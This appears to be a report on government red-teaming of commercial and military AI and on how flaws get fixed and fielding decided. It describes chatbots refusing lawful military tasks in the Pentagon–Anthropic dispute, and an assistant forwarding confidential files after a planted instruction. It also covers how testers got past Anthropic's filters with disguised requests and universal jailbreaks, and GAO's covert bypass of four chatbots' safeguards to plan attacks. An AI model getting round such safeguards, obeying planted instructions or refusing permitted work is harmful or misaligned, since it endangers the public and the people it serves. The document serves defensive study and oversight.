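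Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the testers worked. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly well-defended versions. Anthropic gave them details of the filters' design, lists of known weaknesses and its rules about prohibited requests. The testers could also see the score a filter gave each attempt, which showed them whether a failed attack had come close. A member of the public sees only whether the model answered. The teams were in contact every day during critical periods.

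Hidden instructions could make early versions of the filters miss harmful content, and Anthropic patched those weaknesses. The testers also used various disguises to get harmful requests past the filters, so Anthropic made the filters better at recognising disguised requests.

One universal jailbreak concealed harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed them. Blocking that one method would have left many similar ones available, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness. Anthropic said it did this because the jailbreak belonged to a whole class of weaknesses, while CyberScoop attributed the redesign to the jailbreak's severity. A less harmful flaw can also justify a redesign if engineers keep having to patch new versions of it.

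At least one repair was unfinished when Anthropic published its account in September 2025. The government testers had built a system that automatically improves attacks, and had recently used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its defences. It has not published the attack success rates before and after the redesign, so it is hard to judge whether the redesign was worth the effort.

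A developer can also leave a particular model out of an arrangement like this. In September 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing and limited the model to selected American organisations, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported. UK AISI could still find flaws later, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before the first customers had the model.

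### The filter for questions about nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, looks after America's nuclear weapons. After its staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, they and Anthropic started to build a defence, so the government helped design the fix as well as find the problem.

The NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development and not nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a filter. Neither side could simply hand over real examples for testing, because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning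 AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. The NNSA checked whether the filter's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every mistake involved a harmful prompt, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (an overall error rate of 3.8% divided by a 5.2% error rate on harmful prompts). If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no mistakes on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4%.

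Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter, because nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. Suppose 100,000 conversations on the subject are harmless and ten are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten harmful ones.

Anthropic has tested the filter on some of Claude's traffic. It raised false alarms, including on conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because their prompts were deliberately alarming and they were not trying to evade the filter.

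Anthropic concluded that the filter worked well with real users, but it does not appear to have published error rates from real use or any later assessment. The company planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A spokesperson said those developers could easily adopt it, but there is no public sign of how many have.

### What outsiders can confirm

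The accounts of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's biological safeguards and the Constitutional Classifiers come largely from the companies. Both government institutes published short statements, but they had done the testing and so were not independent. NIST confirmed that CAISI's work had led to "concrete security improvements", and the AI Security Institute confirmed that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Both referred readers to the companies' posts for everything else. The basic facts are probably reliable, because it would have been awkward for either company to invent a repair that two governments had supposedly tested. The judgements about how well the repairs worked are less reliable.

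CyberScoop asked one outsider, Md Raz, a doctoral student who researches AI security at New York University. He said that in his experience commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. This fits the companies' accounts, but he was talking about models in general and had not tested these repairs.

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with CNN. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Claude, one of the two exceptions, discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. ChatGPT was among the eight, although government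 teams had spent months on OpenAI's safeguards too. The test was independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it covered ordinary violence, which CAISI and UK AISI had not been helping them to block.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, tested commercial chatbots in the spring of 2026 without telling their developers. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the GAO how people could misuse chatbots. Its report, dated 16 October, became public on 18 November.

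GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose the most popular American platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators posing as ordinary users asked two of the chatbots, chosen at random, for help with an imaginary bombing meant to cause mass casualties. They asked the other two for help with an imaginary attack on the electricity grid. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and models from the GPT-5 series.

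All four platforms had safeguards that responded, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past them every time. Each platform supplied usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) notes that the investigators put the plans together themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience.

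They then checked the plans through research, site visits and conversations with experts, and judged them "largely viable". WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions errors such as misplaced roads in one case and walls that would have blocked the view in another. GAO did not test every instruction, and it assessed whether the information would help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

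The companies' monitoring also reacted unevenly. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The delay is relevant to OpenAI's argument that a ban would stop someone who was developing a jailbreak, although GAO did not identify the company. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether these deletions were safety measures or faults.

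All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that paid American accounts like the investigators' had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. That may be true on average, but it suggests that an attacker could get milder treatment simply by using a paid American account.

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. Its main objection, reported in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), was that GAO had not measured uplift, because it never compared what someone could do with a chatbot to what they could do without one. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. GAO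 agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few tests for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the platforms.

OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It also reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that this model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. By OpenAI's count, only three of the original responses had broken its policies, and Astra refused the requests behind those three.

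No outsider has verified this retest, and verification would not fix the problem with reusing recorded requests. The investigators chose each request after reading the previous reply. If Astra refuses the fifth request in a conversation, the recorded sixth no longer follows, whereas a real attacker would reword the fifth or try something else. OpenAI has shown that the recorded requests no longer work, but a proper retest would give GAO's investigators another 12 hours with the new model.

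A covert test shows what an ordinary account can do when the company is not expecting an attack, but it also makes the results harder to reproduce because the developer's engineers did not see the test happen. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps improve its safeguards. GAO had good reason to withhold its prompts from the public report, but it should give each company the full record of its own chatbot's test under a secrecy agreement. Without that record, the company may be unable to repair exactly what GAO found.

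Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of computer security, told Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that the agency had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all, but he thought silence would mean ignoring the problem. As a compromise, GAO left out the prompts, the recipes and the name of the chatbot behind each plan, so customers cannot tell which company had which weakness. By publication, months had passed since the tests, which gave the companies time to make changes.

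GAO's investigation shows that safeguards on widely used products could still be beaten after more than a year of government testing at two of the four companies. It does not show whether the repairs of 2025 worked, because GAO did not try to hijack an agent or ask about biological or nuclear weapons. Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series belong to model families that government teams had tested. The most likely reason their safeguards could still be beaten is that developers put their strongest filters on a few subjects, so a repair to a biology filter does little to stop someone asking about explosives. When a company replies that "we have strengthened our safeguards," the agency should ask which subjects the change covers.

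### Why military systems take longer to fix

OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent in a day because it had the code, the computers and permission to change both. With a military system, a contractor may have the code, an army unit may have the computers, and a test office may have the authority to approve changes.

Fixing a flaw may require new training data. If a printed pattern hides lorries from a drone's camera, for example, the developer needs pictures of lorries with similar patterns, taken from different heights and in different weather, to retrain the software. Someone has to print the patterns, borrow the lorries and fly the drone. Five types of lorry, four heights and three kinds of weather already make 60 combinations. Computer-generated pictures are cheaper, but the software may learn to recognise the simulated pattern and still miss a real one. The best footage may come from military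 operations, and the company's engineers may not be allowed to see it or copy it to their own computers.

If an attacker poisoned the training data, adding more pictures may not be enough. The developer has to find the bad examples, remove them and train the model again from a version made before the poisoning. A contractor that did not keep its old data and models may have to start over.

**Repeating the tests.** A change to the AI can affect how the whole machine behaves, so the military may have to certify it again. The hypothetical supply vehicle stopped because its software gave more weight to the camera than to the lidar. Its engineers could give the lidar more weight instead, but lidar can make tall grass look solid, so the vehicle might then stop more often when nobody is attacking it. Testing each version of the fix for this problem, with 20 normal runs and 20 attacked ones, would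 take another week on the range.

Delays like this long predate the current interest in AI. In a 2018 report, GAO described a weapons programme that was supposed to install patches within three weeks but needed months because of the testing involved, according to The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018). Skipping the tests would be reckless, since a faulty update to a vehicle can kill its users. It would be better to make repeated testing cheaper. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon's test policies require an iterative approach using digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a system. The Pentagon agreed, but the recommendation was still open in March 2026. Testers could use a digital twin to rule out bad fixes before booking the range, although the final version would still need real runs.

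OpenAI can protect every ChatGPT user at once by changing the system on its own computers, but an army with 200 drones may have to update them one at a time, at bases in several countries, and some will be on operations or under repair. For weeks, some drones will still run the version with the known weakness. Units need a list of which drones have the update and a temporary precaution for the rest, such as having an operator check the thermal camera before reporting that a field is empty. The army should also keep the old version in case the new one causes accidents.

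An enemy who captures an updated drone may be able to compare its software with an older drone's and work out what changed. That could reveal the original flaw while other drones still have it. Updating drones near the enemy at about the same time is therefore safer, even if this delays the first installations.

If a red team classifies its report, one cleared engineer at the company may not be enough to fix the flaw. That engineer may not understand the faulty code and cannot share the classified part of the report with the uncleared colleague who wrote it, so the two may have to guess at the cause.

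The NNSA's work with Anthropic suggests a way round this. Its specialists kept their classified knowledge to themselves and wrote a list that uncleared staff could use. A red team could likewise tell a drone's manufacturer that the recognition software relies too heavily on the outlines of vehicles, without revealing which pattern exploits this weakness or which foreign army has that pattern. The team would then run the secret attack on each new version of the software and tell the engineers only whether it passed.

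This is slower than letting the developer see the attack, and the developer may spend weeks repairing the wrong thing. If it submits enough versions, one may also pass by luck. The red team should keep several variations of the attack secret and use a fresh one for the final retest. It should also check that the repair doesn't reveal the attack, since a filter for one particular pattern describes that pattern fairly well.

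## Deciding whether a military system may be fielded

An army that finds a weakness in its drones may need them before the repair is ready. Someone then has to decide whether soldiers are better off with flawed drones or none. A red team can inform that decision but has no authority to make it.

### Who decides in the US military

For most weapons and vehicles, the decision belongs to the milestone decision authority, the official who approves each stage of a purchase. Depending on the programme's size, this may be a senior Pentagon official or someone in the army, navy or air force.

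In developmental testing of the driverless supply vehicle, the programme office and the manufacturer check whether it meets its specification, for instance whether it detects a ditch from 30 metres away. In operational testing, a separate military test agency gives the vehicle to ordinary soldiers and sees whether they can complete missions with it. Another official must accept the cybersecurity risk before the vehicle's computers can connect to a military network. This security authorisation mostly covers passwords, software updates and connections, so a vehicle could get it even if a printed pattern fools its camera.

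The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for the most important programmes and reports the results to the Defense Secretary and Congress. A major weapons programme generally cannot go into full production until it has finished its operational tests. But the law does not require good results, and the director cannot veto the purchase.

*DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2023) requires operational cybersecurity tests to include representative users and a realistic environment. Where relevant, the tests can also include the help desk, the network's defenders and any other system that exchanges data with the one under test. For AI, those other systems matter because an attacker could use them to feed in false data. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) describes a newer manual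 that covers cyber testing during development, when design changes are still fairly cheap.

### Operational tests of AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers have to evaluate the AI as part of the complete system, including its operators, and keep evaluating it after the system is fielded.

Under the manual's data rules, developers and testers share one set of test data so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers also need an independent set that the developers never see, with some conditions that differ from those in training and some misleading inputs. For example, if a company had trained its drone only on summer footage, the independent set might include snow.

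Testers must also consider whether engineers changed the model before installing it. Engineers often compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, which can alter its behaviour, so results from the full-sized model are weak evidence of how the drone will behave.

The manual requires testers to assess the consequences of vulnerabilities in the complete system, but it lists performance under adversarial attack only among the things that testing of the model "may include". A programme office in a hurry could therefore skip this test. An agency that wants a red team should write one into the test plan and reserve time on the test range.

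As issued in December 2024, the manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. It therefore suits a drone that recognises lorries much better than a chatbot that writes intelligence reports.

Guidance on developmental testing is also unfinished. The Pentagon issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and followed it in September with a guidebook on autonomous systems, which the Department of Defense (2026) has posted online. The office responsible acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools are still emerging and that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively.

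### The extra review for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023, applies to weapons with autonomous functions. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not apply to the supply vehicle, which is unarmed, but it would if the army added a gun that picked its own targets.

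Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do this by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon, without anyone having to approve every shot.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the review before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

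The directive's test standard comes close to requiring a red team. A weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. An ordinary accuracy test cannot show that, because its test images are fixed. The weapon also needs new tests after its software changes, including through machine learning. The reviewing officials should therefore ask which version the red team attacked and whether the attackers could change their methods during the test.

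### Fewer test officials and new duties from Congress

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended contractor support for the operational test director's office and cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

The army, navy and air force still run operational tests through their own agencies, but the cuts left fewer people outside those services to question the test plans, at a time when AI was making the plans harder to assess. A reviewer needs to know, for example, whether the test data resemble the training data and whether 20 runs can support the conclusion. The harm will be hard to measure because the records of a weak test that nobody challenged look the same as those of a good one.

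Congress has asked for more assessment of AI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires a Pentagon-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as data poisoning and model tampering, and a security framework for companies that develop AI for the department. Section 1533 creates a team from across the department to develop a standard way of assessing models by June 2027, when the Pentagon will have been using commercial chatbots on a large scale for a year and a half.

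### Clinicians as red-teamers

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced in January 2025 that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts had red-teamed three popular language models for possible use in military medicine. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with the office, in partnership with the Defense Health Agency and the Pentagon office that manages electronic health records. Participants also came from the military's medical university and the armed services.

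The participants tested two uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. A clinician might notice that a fluent summary has left out a patient's allergy, an omission that a jailbreak specialist could easily miss.

The figure of 800 is a count of findings, not an error rate, and it does not show how many prompts the participants tried, how many findings described the same weakness, or how many could have hurt a patient. The office planned to use the results to build benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers and to shape its policies. The models were still candidates for medical work, so the exercise came early enough to affect the choice of product. An agency repeating it should also keep some findings out of any published benchmark and use them as a secret test.

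### The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies

In the summer of 2025, the same office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype agreement. The company would use its "risk forecasting" in working with defence experts to anticipate and reduce hostile uses of AI, and the two sides would exchange performance data and user feedback.

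Risk forecasting can help a red team choose its attacks. Forecasters might predict that foreign agents will plant instructions in documents an AI assistant reads, but testers still have to plant some themselves and see whether the assistant follows them. Anthropic's description did not set a passing score or give anyone the power to delay fielding.

OpenAI published part of a later agreement, from February 2026, on using its models for classified work. The extract cites Directive 3000.09 and calls for rigorous testing in realistic conditions before the military uses AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This mostly repeats a duty the Pentagon already had.

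Google and OpenAI let the Pentagon use their models for "any lawful government purpose", according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. No red team can test every lawful purpose, so the official who approves a model should list the uses supported by evidence and require a new decision for any other use, even if the contract allows it.

### Chatbots on GenAI.mil

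GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. TechRadar put the number of active users by then at 1.7 million, out of about 3 million eligible people.

Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department's announcements about the models emphasised their clearance at Impact Level 5, which covers cloud services that store and process sensitive but unclassified data. The clearance is good evidence that the Pentagon checked how the service protects files, but it doesn't show how often a model invents facts, whether an instruction planted in a document can hijack it, or whether staff notice its mistakes.

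CAISI and UK AISI have tested models from some of the same companies, but their results may not apply to the military versions. ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for the portal, could have different instructions, filters and connections from the product they tested.

Modest evidence may be enough for much of the portal's intended work. ChatGPT Mil is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administrative work with many unclassified documents. If it fills in a travel form incorrectly, a clerk can correct the form. The danger grows when people who use it every day for forms start using it for tasks nobody has tested it on.

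### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

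The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives more details from CNN's four sources. An analyst had given a chatbot information about the ship's manifest and classified intercepts, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report. Service members were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials rechecked the evidence and found the mistake. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

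CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or an internal government system. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raised the possibility that it was GenAI.mil. That seems fairly unlikely, because the portal is cleared for unclassified data and the analyst used classified intercepts. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* pointed out that it is also unclear what checks the report went through before it circulated.

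Nobody can therefore say whether the chatbot had passed any tests, but it could have passed most of the tests described in earlier sections and still made this mistake. The mistake involved no jailbreak or hijacking, and a capability evaluation would have tested for dangerous skills, not for errors in reading a manifest. The second use of AI may have made things worse by formatting a guess as a finished report.

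A test of this use would have to include the analysts. The testers could give 20 of them a mixture of real and altered manifests, let half use the chatbot, and count the false reports that each group sent. The chatbot's error rate matters less than that count, since a careful analyst would catch some errors that a hurried one might miss. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure to produce reports quickly, so the test should have realistic deadlines.

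In an interview in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said that the chatbot "probably shouldn’t have been used in the way that it was being used", and contrasted it with specialised targeting tools. Choosing a specialised tool is sensible, but its users still have to check its evidence, because such tools can also mislead people. The same article cites a Bloomberg report on the American strike that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. United Nations investigators counted 157 people killed. Officials told Bloomberg that an internal review had blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting system.

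The Pentagon's policy in 2026 was to move faster. Hegseth's January strategy called for giving advanced AI to all 3 million personnel, at every classification level. Officials told CNN that organisations followed different rules for using AI and that no single set of guidelines applied. A simple precaution would be to require every intelligence report to mark the claims that came from AI, and to have a second analyst read the original documents before anyone launches an operation.

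### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed its $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Within nine months, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. The dispute is a warning about what can happen when the government that buys and tests a developer's products can also punish the developer.

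Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute based on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on 26 February. He made his formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

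The government argued that it could not depend on a model that might refuse to help during an operation, when a refusal could cost lives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also told the government that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described the restrictions more broadly than the court did, saying in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

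Anthropic argued that the law was meant for suppliers with malicious intentions, that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that it was punishing the company for its public views. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the appeals court's reading of the law gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

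The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic under a defence procurement law on sabotage by an "adversary". She also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech and permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing it.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it did not require hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. The two courts reached different conclusions about the government's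 motive from the same record. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malice.

The evidence of technical danger had weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. That is largely true of any company that trains and updates a model for the Pentagon, though the others had not refused the contract term.

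Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands unless a court or the Pentagon changes it. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the order as active, although Mondaq adds that they have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

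The Pentagon had a reasonable ground for not buying Claude, because a mission may fail if a planner's software refuses halfway through an operation, whatever the developer's motive. But the exclusion also limits what other companies can use in their work for the Pentagon, and that requires stronger evidence than a decision to buy elsewhere. Michael answers that these companies develop weapons and would face the same restrictions. That argument is good for a contractor that designs missiles but much weaker for one that uses Claude to check invoices.

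A test could have settled part of the disagreement. The Pentagon could have given Claude 500 lawful military tasks, counted the refusals, and run the tasks again after Anthropic made changes. If Claude had refused none in the retest, the Pentagon could have been 95% confident that the refusal rate for similar tasks was below about 0.6%. The test would not have settled the main disagreement, which was whether a supplier may forbid a lawful use by contract.

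The mixing of roles also affects red-team agreements. The department that wanted the contract term also judged whether Anthropic was dangerous for refusing it, and the government's experience with Claude became evidence. The NSA, which is part of the same department, decides which models exceed its cyber threshold. A developer that shows government testers exactly when its model refuses may worry that the findings will end up in an exclusion order, which gives it a reason to share less.

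An agreement can require that someone outside the buying office sign the test report, and that the developer see any finding and have time to answer before an official uses it against the company. It cannot oblige the government to ignore a real danger. The 2018 law already provides for notice and a chance to respond, but the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had not followed that procedure and called the failure harmless, so a developer should not rely on the statute alone.

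### Britain's rules and its defence laboratory

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its main rulebook for AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, from weapons to office software. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess a system's ethical and practical risks throughout its life. Riskier projects need more senior approval, in some cases from ministers.

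The British rules avoid the gap in the American manual because they apply to both an office chatbot and a drone. The American rules are more specific about test data and realistic trials. Britain also has no close equivalent of the American test director, who reports to Congress on whether weapons work. The British system therefore depends more on the ministry's willingness to challenge its own projects.

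The ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) works with companies and allied governments on trials. In April 2023 it hosted a British, American and Australian trial in which the teams retrained AI models while drones were in flight and exchanged models between countries. Retraining that quickly could speed up repairs to a military system, but if a model changes during a mission, no red team has tested the new version.

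Later that year Dstl took part in TORVICE, an Australian trial in which robotic ground vehicles carried out missions while testers attacked them with lasers and electronic interference and disrupted their navigation. The trial is a useful precedent for SABER, although it focused more on sensors and signals than on attacks against the AI itself. Dstl is also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the British government launched in November 2024 to bring its security agencies together with universities and industry. Like DARPA, Dstl can develop attack methods without having to defend buying a particular vehicle.

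### Making the decision

An official with a red team's report can field the system without special limits, restrict it to uses in which the flaws matter less, delay it while someone repairs it or gathers evidence, or reject it. Fielding it without special limits makes sense if the flaws would do little harm or the owner has fixed and retested them.

How serious a flaw is depends on the mission. A drone that misses one lorry in ten may be well worth using to survey flood damage but disastrous for warning of an ambush. The official also has to compare the system with what soldiers would use instead, because delaying a driverless supply vehicle may mean sending people down a dangerous road.

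Limits on how a system may be used work only if soldiers can follow them under pressure, so they should be specific instructions such as "check the thermal camera before reporting an empty field" rather than "use with caution." The written decision should state the software version, who accepted the risk and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, a temporary restriction tends to become permanent or be forgotten.

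The findings in this table are invented, and the choices are suggestions.

| Finding | Severity | Available fix | Limits on use | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email assistant forwards confidential files after reading a planted instruction | High, since one email could expose many files | Remove its access to those files within hours, then retest | No access to confidential files | Field after the retest |
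| A printed pattern hides lorries from a drone's ordinary camera | High for warning of attacks, low for mapping | Retrain the software over several months | Operator checks the thermal camera; no use as the only warning of an attack | Restrict |
| An attack stops a supply vehicle on about one trip in three | Moderate for routine supplies, high for urgent ammunition | Change how the software combines its sensors, then spend a week retesting | Routine trips only, with a lorry in reserve | Restrict |
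| A chatbot handles forms well, but nobody has tested it on intelligence | Unknown, possibly catastrophic | Test it with analysts working to realistic deadlines | Administrative work only | Field for forms, delay for intelligence |
| A model refuses 4% of lawful planning tasks | Low if a person can take over, high if nobody can | Ask the developer to adjust the model, or use a second supplier | No task that depends on the model alone | Restrict |
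| Someone may have poisoned a drone's training data | Unknown, because the trigger is unknown | Retrain from clean data, if the contractor kept any | None that anyone could rely on | Delay |
| An armed drone selects the wrong targets when an enemy interferes with its sensors | Extreme | None without a new design | None, because interference is likely wherever the army would use it | Reject |
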